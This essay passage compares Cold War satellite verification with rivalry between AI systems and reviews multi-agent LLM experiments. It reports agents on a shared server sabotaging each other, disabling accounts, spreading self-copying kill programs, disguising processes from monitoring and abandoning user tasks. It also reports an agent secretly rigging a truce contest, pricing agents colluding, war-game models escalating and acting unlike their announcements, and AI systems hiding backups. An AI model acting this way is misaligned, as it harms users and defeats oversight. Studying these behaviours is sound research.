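A rival would most like to rule out a second copy of the system on machines the rival doesn't know about, but a proof about the first copy can't do that. Counting chips helps, but if inspectors accounted for 99 percent of a million advanced chips, 10,000 would still be missing, and one can be enough to run a small model. A stored backup uses no advanced chips. A system also can't prove that it doesn't know of a flaw in its rival's software, or that it hasn't trained a successor somewhere else.

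This uncertainty also has a benefit, because a rival that can't rule out hidden copies has to allow for retaliation, even from a system that has disclosed everything.

Agreements are more practical for things that are hard to hide, as they were for battleships. Daley suggests starting with very large training runs, because they need many chips and a lot of power, and inspectors could detect them before the model is finished. But the computing power used in training becomes a poorer measure of capability as training methods improve, and a finished model can gain abilities by using more computing power when it runs. Daley also expects that the side that is ahead will refuse monitoring if it thinks a lead in AI would be decisive.

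## Reconnaissance satellites and Open Skies in the Cold War

Satellites can observe a rival without the permission that inspectors need. In the early Cold War, the United States knew little about Soviet forces. By the end of 1961, its satellites had photographed much of the territory where Soviet long-range missiles were most likely to be. This change is a historical test of whether seeing a rival reduces the pressure to hide from it or to strike it first.

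### The offer at Geneva

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The proposal became known as Open Skies. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded how the Soviet leaders responded when Eisenhower explained the idea to them that evening.

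Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, entirely opposed Open Skies. He thought the flights would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and that the two sides should ease tension by reducing armaments. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but only about wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime such photographs would reassure both sides against a surprise attack.

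The exchange would have been uneven, because the Soviets could already learn much about American bases from newspapers and public maps. In October the United States offered to extend the flights to other countries, which would have opened its overseas bases to inspection. According to records that ICAAD hosts, the Soviet Union did not accept this either. Secrecy also helped Khrushchev bluff about Soviet missiles. The State Department's history of the U-2 incident describes him refusing inspections while claiming to have many intercontinental missiles.

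### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American officials feared a "bomber gap", in which the Soviet Union would build long-range bombers faster than the United States. From 1956 the United States photographed Soviet airfields from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, and found far fewer bombers than the officials had feared. The flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 with a missile and captured its pilot.

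By then the officials were more worried about intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States in about half an hour. In an earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, American analysts considered three possible Soviet missile programs. Under the fastest, the Soviets could be highly confident by about mid-1961 that their first salvo would severely damage most American bomber bases. A country that expects to lose its bombers this way has a reason to launch them early in a crisis.

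Corona, a CIA satellite program, provided a way to check by photographing the ground and dropping the film back to Earth. According to the encyclopedia article *Satellites, Spy*, the first twelve attempts failed either to reach orbit or to return film, and the program began to work in August 1960.

In September 1961, the American intelligence agencies cut their joint estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers from 50–100 to 10–25. The table combines this estimate with the 1960 forecasts in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

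| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The State Department has since published much of the September *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). The text still omits the source of the new evidence, much of which came from Corona. The analysts knew what to look for because installations at Soviet test ranges closely resembled missile sites in the field. They had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible missile complexes were in places the analysts had not suspected. The upper figure of 25 allowed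 for a few working complexes that they might have missed.

Better evidence narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. Earlier that summer, according to a document in the State Department's records, estimates within the intelligence agencies had ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. By September the range was 10 to about 50. Most of the agencies now thought Soviet ICBMs were only a limited threat to American nuclear forces, but Air Force intelligence still considered them a serious one.

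### The same photographs as a list of targets

In the September estimate, analysts also located about 50 sites for medium-range missiles, with about 200 launch pads, in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. They had thought these missiles belonged to mobile units, but now found that most or all of the units used fixed sites. The sites were "soft", meaning they had little protection against a nuclear blast.

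Finding fewer launchers than expected also makes a strike look easier. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, it has a 37 percent chance of destroying all of them if there are a hundred and a 78 percent chance if there are twenty-five.

Ou's strike formula uses one success probability for both sides. Suppose instead that an American strike succeeds with probability *q* and a Soviet one with probability *s*. Waiting then costs the United States *rsM* on average, where *r* is the chance of a Soviet attack and *M* is the loss from destruction. Striking costs it (1 − *q*)*sM* + *K*, where *K* is the attacker's other losses. Striking is better if *r* is above

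1 − *q* + *K*/(*sM*).

Suppose *K* is a twentieth of *M*, and American planners at first believe *q* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.7. Their threshold for striking is 67 percent. Photographs then reveal a much smaller Soviet force, and the planners revise *q* to 0.7 and *s* to 0.2. The threshold falls to 55 percent, which makes a first strike more attractive. But with the roles reversed, the formula gives a Soviet threshold of 87 percent, about twice the 43 percent the planners had assumed, so they have much less reason to expect an attack. In this invented example, the photographs could make war more or less likely, depending on which effect is larger.

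The United States did not attack in 1961, although its advantage was likely to shrink. A later estimate in the State Department's records put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers by mid-1964. In Powell's terms, this was a large shift in power that American officials could foresee. But most of the Soviet ability to hit the United States lay in bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and the Soviets also had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly within range of Europe. Even a perfect strike on the ICBMs would have left enough weapons for a terrible retaliation, so the case is weak evidence that better information kept the peace.

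### Exposure and the missiles in Cuba

Exposing Soviet weakness may have encouraged Khrushchev to take a different risk. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones. Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had, but he could no longer count on the Americans to overestimate them. The next year he secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. He had plenty of these, and from Cuba they could reach American cities.

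American analysts judged in a *National Intelligence Estimate* of March 1963, after the crisis, that the Soviets were unwilling to accept strategic inferiority and would try to offset it "by other means". This fits the idea that exposure pushed Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, but doesn't establish it. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he would have been short of ICBMs even if Gilpatric had said nothing.

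Aerial photography also helped to contain the Cuban missile crisis. A U-2 photographed the missile sites in October 1962 while crews were still preparing them, which gave President Kennedy time to impose a blockade and negotiate.

### Why the Soviet Union came to tolerate satellites

The Soviet Union could refuse to admit Eisenhower's aircraft and could shoot down a U-2, but it had no easy way to stop satellites. It was also in a poor position to complain, because Sputnik, its first satellite, had flown over other countries in 1957 without their permission. Soviet diplomats nevertheless argued for a time at the United Nations that spying from space should be illegal.

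The Soviets dropped this demand in 1963, about a year after they began operating their own photographic satellites. Attacking American satellites would now have put the Soviet ones at risk. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that satellites gave both countries unprecedented amounts of information and ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War. The Soviets could accept this arrangement without trusting the Americans, because neither side could easily stop the other's surveillance and each wanted to continue its own.

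Two agreements made the arrangement formal in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each country would check the other's compliance with its own remote monitoring equipment, chiefly satellites, which the agreements called "national technical means". Both agreements barred each side from interfering with these means or using deliberate concealment to impede them. Neither side had to change its construction practices, so both could go on building missiles under factory roofs.

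The interim agreement's limits also depended on what satellites could see, so they covered silos and submarine launch tubes but not the warheads inside them. Both countries then fitted many of their missiles with several warheads each, and the number of warheads rose sharply while the number of launchers changed little.

### The Open Skies Treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal in May 1989. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began negotiations in February 1990. Governments signed the treaty in March 1992. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

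As Davis explains in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory, including military bases. The United States had a quota of 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus jointly, while other members had 12 or fewer. Members carried out more than 1,500 flights in all. Satellites could often take equally good or better pictures, but most members had little or no access to them, and aircraft can fly below cloud and choose their own routes.

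The members argued about the rules for years. From 2010 Russia barred flights along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent. Georgia banned Russian flights in response, and in 2018 this dispute prevented the members from agreeing on quotas, so no regular flights took place. Russia had also limited flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised region between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States restricted flights over Hawaii in return, then left the treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations that the other members did not think serious enough to endanger it.

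Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise not to pass their images of Russia to the United States. It also wanted a guarantee that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European members rejected its ultimatum but remained willing to talk, as Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia withdrew in December 2021. The 32 remaining members can no longer fly over Russia or Belarus, where almost a third of all flights had taken place.

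Putin's complaint resembled Khrushchev's in 1955. Putin expected NATO countries to pass their photographs to the Americans, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States in return.

### What inspection remains in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. Before the pandemic, the two countries made eighteen inspections a year under the treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026). The inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and both countries then stopped exchanging the data the treaty required.

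President Trump declined a Russian proposal to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports. Neither country's nuclear forces are now subject to binding limits or inspections, though the two still notify each other of missile launches. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

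Satellites can still do part of the inspectors' work. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes State Department assessments that Russia made no large-scale breach of the limits after it suspended the treaty, but may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. American officials reached that conclusion without visiting Russian bases, so national technical means were good enough to rule out a large breach, but not to determine whether there was a small one. The federation suggests that a future agreement could rely on government and commercial satellites instead of inspectors.

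New START's ban on interfering with national technical means also lapsed. If a missile-warning satellite stopped working, analysts could suspect an attack was under way. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the New START talks, expects estimates of Russian forces to become less precise and commanders to ask for more weapons as a result.

### Whether states with satellites fight less

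The Cold War involved only two superpowers, so it is hard to tell from their record alone how much satellites mattered. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) looked for a broader pattern in pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They counted only high-casualty militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another.

A pair was less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it was not necessarily large.

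Early and Gartzke explain the result in an article for the Lowy Institute. Most spying works only while it is secret, because a target that discovers a spy or a hacked computer can shut off access. A satellite can keep watching even when everyone knows it is there. An attacker that knows it is being watched can't count on surprise, and the defender has less reason to strike early out of fear.

Satellites also help an attacker, yet states that own them don't fight more. Early and Gartzke argue that this is because the weaker side usually makes concessions when an advantage is obvious to both sides. A secret advantage is more tempting to use in an attack because, as in Fearon's account, revealing the advantage can destroy it. If they are right, the peace they measured may exist partly because weaker states gave way.

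The statistics can't show that satellites caused the difference. Early and Gartzke accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But the first states to operate such satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, also had nuclear weapons, which might have deterred large attacks even without satellites. Few states owned satellites for most of the period, so much of the evidence comes from a handful of unusual countries.

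Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a hard case for the theory. Shortly beforehand, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could not hide its build-up, and that Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise. In 360info they compared satellites to security cameras, which usually deter criminals but sometimes only record the crime, and noted that satellite images had helped Ukraine prepare its defences. One invasion doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but it shows that watching troops doesn't always reveal what they will do. Everyone could see the Russian forces, and many observers still thought Putin was bluffing.

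### What carries over to rival AI systems

The Soviet missile program was slow enough for satellites to follow. In September 1961, American analysts thought the Soviets might later add as many as 150 launchers a year. At that rate, a month without photographs would have left only about a dozen new launchers uncounted. To build that fast, the Soviets would first have needed a major construction program, which the analysts expected to detect.

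Large data centres are also slow to build and hard to hide, so governments could adapt the 1972 rules by promising not to disguise them or interfere with satellites that monitor them. But a database of known sites would also be a list of targets, as the missile estimate was.

Satellites can't track software in the same way, because running small copies on rented machines or loading new weights in an existing data centre changes nothing outside the buildings. The superpowers had a milder version of this problem when they put more warheads in silos they had already declared, but building and installing those warheads took years, while new weights can be loaded in an afternoon.

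To learn about such changes, a rival would have to look inside the system's machines. If it did so without permission, it would have to keep its access secret, unlike the owner of a satellite, and might be tempted to use that access to attack before losing it. Monitoring that the target didn't know about also wouldn't reassure it.

A ban on concealment would be much harder to apply to AI software than to missile silos. A silo could remain visible from orbit without giving the other side any control over the missile. AI developers encrypt their weights and network traffic to prevent theft, and the same encryption prevents rivals from inspecting them.

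The superpowers could also tolerate having their silos counted partly because they had other weapons that were harder to find, such as missiles on submarines. Hidden backups could likewise let an AI system reveal its main data centres without exposing everything it needs to survive. But an AI system could secretly add a backup in minutes, while a submarine took years to build.

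## What language-model agents do when they meet rivals

States, trading bots and malware are only indirect evidence about how rival AI systems would treat each other. Since 2024, several researchers have set language models against one another and recorded what they did. Most of the experiments were games in which a model chose its moves from a list, but in one experiment the agents controlled working computers and came into conflict while doing ordinary programming.

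### A fight over one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the programming experiment, which researchers based on something they had seen in real use. They gave three copies of one Claude model a virtual machine each and access to a fourth, which ran an application's back end. They told each copy to rewrite that back end in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

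The agents shared one back end, so each agent's ordinary work undid the work of the others. Agents based on every model soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs, some of them self-copying, that repeatedly found and shut down rivals' programs.

Some agents also disguised what they were running. One planned to make its program look like a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Another gave a harmless-sounding name to a program that shut down rivals. The agents already knew they had rivals by then, so they were hiding which programs were theirs and what those programs were for. Mirai hid its processes in a similar way, but its programmers had planned this in advance, while these agents thought of it during the conflict.

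Each agent believed the other side had started the conflict. The attacks were therefore retaliation for harm that nobody had intended, rather than pre-emptive or preventive in the strict sense. The mistake still resembles the chain of suspicion, because each agent inferred hostility from behaviour that had an innocent explanation.

How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one agent forced the others out or never ended. In some episodes, an agent gave up.

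Even with the more capable models, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out in some episodes, though the agents later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The strike formula does not easily explain this reversal. An agent with full control of the server could almost certainly remove its rivals, and they could not strike back, so *q* was close to 1 and the threshold for striking was close to zero. An agent that cared only about finishing its task should have kept the others out. A Mythos Preview agent considering a lockout noted that it could harm "real colleagues", which suggests that concern for other people's work played some part.

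Agents that made a truce typically explained their conflicting instructions and apologised in written messages, removed their harmful programs, and asked a human to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave way, abandoning what their users had asked them to do. One contestant had privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, so an agent could conceal its intentions even while making peace.

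The agents could leave each other messages in every version of the experiment, so it can't show how many truces depended on communication. The older models had the same opportunity but mostly failed to use it. Anthropic suggests that they did worse because they rarely considered the other agents' goals.

In this experiment, a defeated agent lost only its assignment. Every agent in an episode also ran on the same model, so a Mythos 5 agent never met an agent running on a less cooperative model. The 98 percent figure might be much lower in a mixed group.

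### Attacking on the first move

A much simpler game shows more clearly why agents strike first. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended at the first attack or after ten rounds. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each agent from best to worst: attacking a side that held back, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while holding back.

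In the basic version, two agents played without knowing how long the game would last. Each of the other versions changed one feature. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each played 20 games of every version.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |
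| Three agents | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |

The agents also recorded their private reasoning. In the basic version, some argued for striking first as a precaution, and others for trying to keep the peace. The precautionary argument is the same as the novel's, and the agents made it without any history of hostility. But the prompt described attacking a peaceful neighbour as the best possible result. In Ou's strike game, by contrast, a peaceful civilization gains nothing by attacking a harmless one. Some of the agents' attacks may therefore have come from greed encouraged by the prompt rather than from fear.

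Chupilkin credits the lower rate of war in the second version to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes that doubtful. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round onward, and nearly all the attacks came in the first, so the agents mostly kept the peace before they had read anything. The lower rate probably came from their knowing that they would be able to talk, or from the way the prompt described a game with messages.

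Getting past the first round mattered more than exchanging messages. Judging by the averages in the table, almost every two-agent game of unknown length that got past the first round stayed peaceful to the end, with or without messages. Because the game had continued, each agent could tell that the other had held back. An agent facing a rival whose strike would destroy it may not get such a low-risk way to learn whether the rival will hold back.

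Some of the extra conflict among three agents may arise simply because one more agent can attack. If each agent independently held back 59 percent of the time, two would keep the peace in 35 percent of games, as in the basic version. Three would fight in 79 percent, close to the observed figure, even if they were no more afraid. Fear may also have contributed, since Chupilkin found more talk of vulnerability and pre-emption with three agents. The third agent was a visible potential attacker, unlike the unseen witness in Korhonen's argument, who might punish a striker.

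When agents knew the game had ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. Attacking is the better choice in the last round, so nobody can expect restraint then. That removes the reason for restraint in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. The agents explicitly reasoned this way, which is good evidence that they can follow a strategic argument, though they may have been repeating one that appears in many game theory textbooks.

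### Simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have given models the role of national leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models ran invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, and the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

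In the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine*, using a US-China crisis with no nuclear options. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the weaker finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". None of the 2026 experiments described here included human players, so they can't show whether people would have behaved any better in the same position.

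Payne ran a tournament of 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. The players led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an action, and then chose one that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

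At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one deliberately. The simulation caused the other two by replacing GPT-5.2's chosen actions with more extreme ones, which it sometimes did to nuclear-level actions to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

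GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four against the other models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of the four games without a deadline and in all eight with one, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But the deadlines came with different stories, and in some of them the state also faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that the effect of time can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenario.

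In the scenario closest to dark-forest reasoning, both leaders were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, that the side which struck first would probably survive, and that failing to pre-empt meant "certain destruction". Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one game, arguing that its window for pre-emption was closing. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions because its intelligence about the enemy was only moderately reliable, and it eventually won. The two models behaved differently under the same instructions, but they also faced different opponents.

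### Deception in the tournament

Each side in Payne's games knew that the other existed and received estimates of its forces, so a model could really hide only its intentions. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84 percent of cases. But at middle levels, from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases.

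According to the description of the procedure, these false announcements couldn't mislead the rival in the same turn, because each side saw the other's announcement only after both had chosen their actions. They could still affect what the rival expected later. The game's design also encouraged mismatches, because agents submitted their announcements and actions separately.

In Payne's most dramatic example of a surprise attack, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then truthfully announced that it would launch several nuclear strikes. A simulated accident turned the strikes into an all-out attack. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had intended to exploit its reputation.

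Rivals made a less aggressive move after only 27 percent of the 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The game was never run without announcements or threats, so this doesn't show whether communication made the crises better or worse.

### How much the instructions explain

The scoring in Payne's tournament rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear attacks reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The models received only verbal descriptions of their options, without the numbers, but they could see territory change hands after each turn. A model that conceded could only lose territory to a rival that kept fighting, which makes it less surprising that none did.

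The prompts also supplied some of the reasoning that the models produced. Claude attributed the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions, yet Payne treats the argument as support for a theory about rising and declining powers. In response to the charge of Cold War priming, Payne argues that the models kept their distinct styles whichever country they led. That is a fair answer about the roles, but not about the scoring, which pushed every model in the same direction.

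GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and the comparison shows how much depends on the set-up.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move, with orders to win, against a side that can't retaliate | 93–100% of decisions |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real nuclear-armed state, from five options | Under 2% of decisions |
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns | 1 of 4 games against other models |
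| Payne, deadline | A crisis of 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games |

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Games in the tournament averaged about 31 decisions, so even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in 47 percent of games. The scoring, the stories and the pressure of a long conflict presumably account for much of the rest.

Fear could not explain a launch in Touchent's game, because the opponent had no nuclear weapons and the game was in its final round. In one version, GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the language, even though its side was certain to win without launching. The prompt included an instruction to win, described launching as immediate victory, and mentioned no victims. The result is evidence about how literally a model follows an aim, but it is hardly any evidence about first strikes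 in self-defence.

Jensen and colleagues ran the best test of whether a model's answers are stable. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models every version of each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. We may therefore learn little about either model from a single game between them.

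They also tested whether a fixed list of options leaves out what a model would prefer. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions about arms control, the models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Models could not express this preference in a game where they can only attack or wait.

### What models may have learned from human texts

Language models learn from human writing, including strategy, history and fiction, and some of their behaviour seems to come from it. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States in the same situations. When they advised China, a quarter of the answers in one sample mentioned China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models could only have learned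 about these countries' doctrines from texts, though giving different advice to countries with different doctrines could be sound.

Touchent also found that launch rates varied with language, which is harder to explain as strategy. In the version where launching was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. To find out why, Touchent varied the language of the prompt and the language the model had to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Only the instruction about reasoning language differed between these prompts, so a poor translation can't explain the difference.

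In Japanese, the model often brought up the morality of killing millions of people, which the prompt had not mentioned. In English, it launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that the difference between the languages comes from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which preserves memories of their victims, but can't establish the cause. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so whatever they had learned from Japanese texts didn't usually stop them from launching.

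The behaviour is also fragile. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, although the risks of striking and waiting were the same. An agent that chose by comparing those risks should not be so sensitive to the instruction.

### When agents cooperate

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes incidents reported in 2026 in which agents from the same developer discovered each other and cooperated instead of fighting.

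In pricing experiments, agents that are supposed to compete have also cooperated. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each seller profits when its rivals keep their prices high, and it can see at once if one cuts them. Two agents that must each rewrite the same program have less to gain from cooperating, which helps explain why the same company's models fought over a server.

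Copies of one model may predict each other more easily, but this doesn't always help them cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Identical agents could likewise all hold back or all attack at once.

Agents that rely on what others tell them also need to recognise lies. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. The agents could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. An agent that meets a single rival has no second source to check its claims against, as in the bargaining experiments where a false claim about costs prevented a deal.

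### What a direct test would need

In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2024) had language models play civilizations that could hide, fight or cooperate. They gave each civilization a pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlook. Militarist civilizations attacked weaker neighbours, which the researchers took as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against broadcasting to aliens. But they had programmed militarists to do this, and a second agent rejected decisions that didn't fit a civilization's outlook. One civilization, named "Three Body" after Liu's trilogy, justified its preparations for war by referring to "this dark forest universe".

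The isolationists watched their neighbours for a while, then approached those that seemed to pose little danger, rather than simply hiding. But the researchers had assigned their outlook too, so the experiment can't show that an agent would choose this strategy.

In a direct test, agents would start without knowing whether any others were present. They could hide at some loss, search for others, and decide what to do about any they found. A strike might fail, and a surviving target could strike back. Some runs would include other agents that nobody had detected, because Dam showed that their presence can reverse the case for striking. The agents could also propose options the researchers had not listed, such as an inspection or an appeal to a human.

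The prompt would have to leave out Liu's vocabulary and avoid saying that attacking is best or that hesitation is fatal. Researchers could then separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time:

- **Instructions.** Reword the task, or replace "win" with "finish your work", while leaving the risks alone. A large change in behaviour would point to the wording.
- **Human texts.** Turn the planets into companies or computer programs, or have the agents reason in another language. If they strike only when the story involves aliens or missiles, they are probably following familiar stories.
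- **Strategic reasoning.** Keep the words and change only the numbers. Suppose one neighbour in ten is hostile and the agent wants only to survive. By Ou's formula, it should strike when strikes succeed 95 percent of the time. When they succeed only 20 percent of the time, it should wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 80 percent.

The same approach works for hiding. An agent that reasons strategically should hide less as contact becomes more valuable or hiding less effective, while one that has only learned that hiding is wise would hide regardless.

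Answers vary so much between runs that each setting would need many repetitions. A hundred would usually be enough to tell a strike rate of 40 percent from one of 60. Tests that put different models in the same game, allow or block messages, and include human players would show whether the results depend on agents meeting copies of themselves.

The shared server may be a better setting for such a test than a war game. Touchent had to present the nuclear decision as a board game because several models refused to answer otherwise, and a model may treat a board game quite differently from a real rival. On an isolated network where a permanent lockout stood in for destruction, an agent could come across traces of another while doing routine work. It would then have to decide whether to hide its own programs before it knew the other agent's goals.
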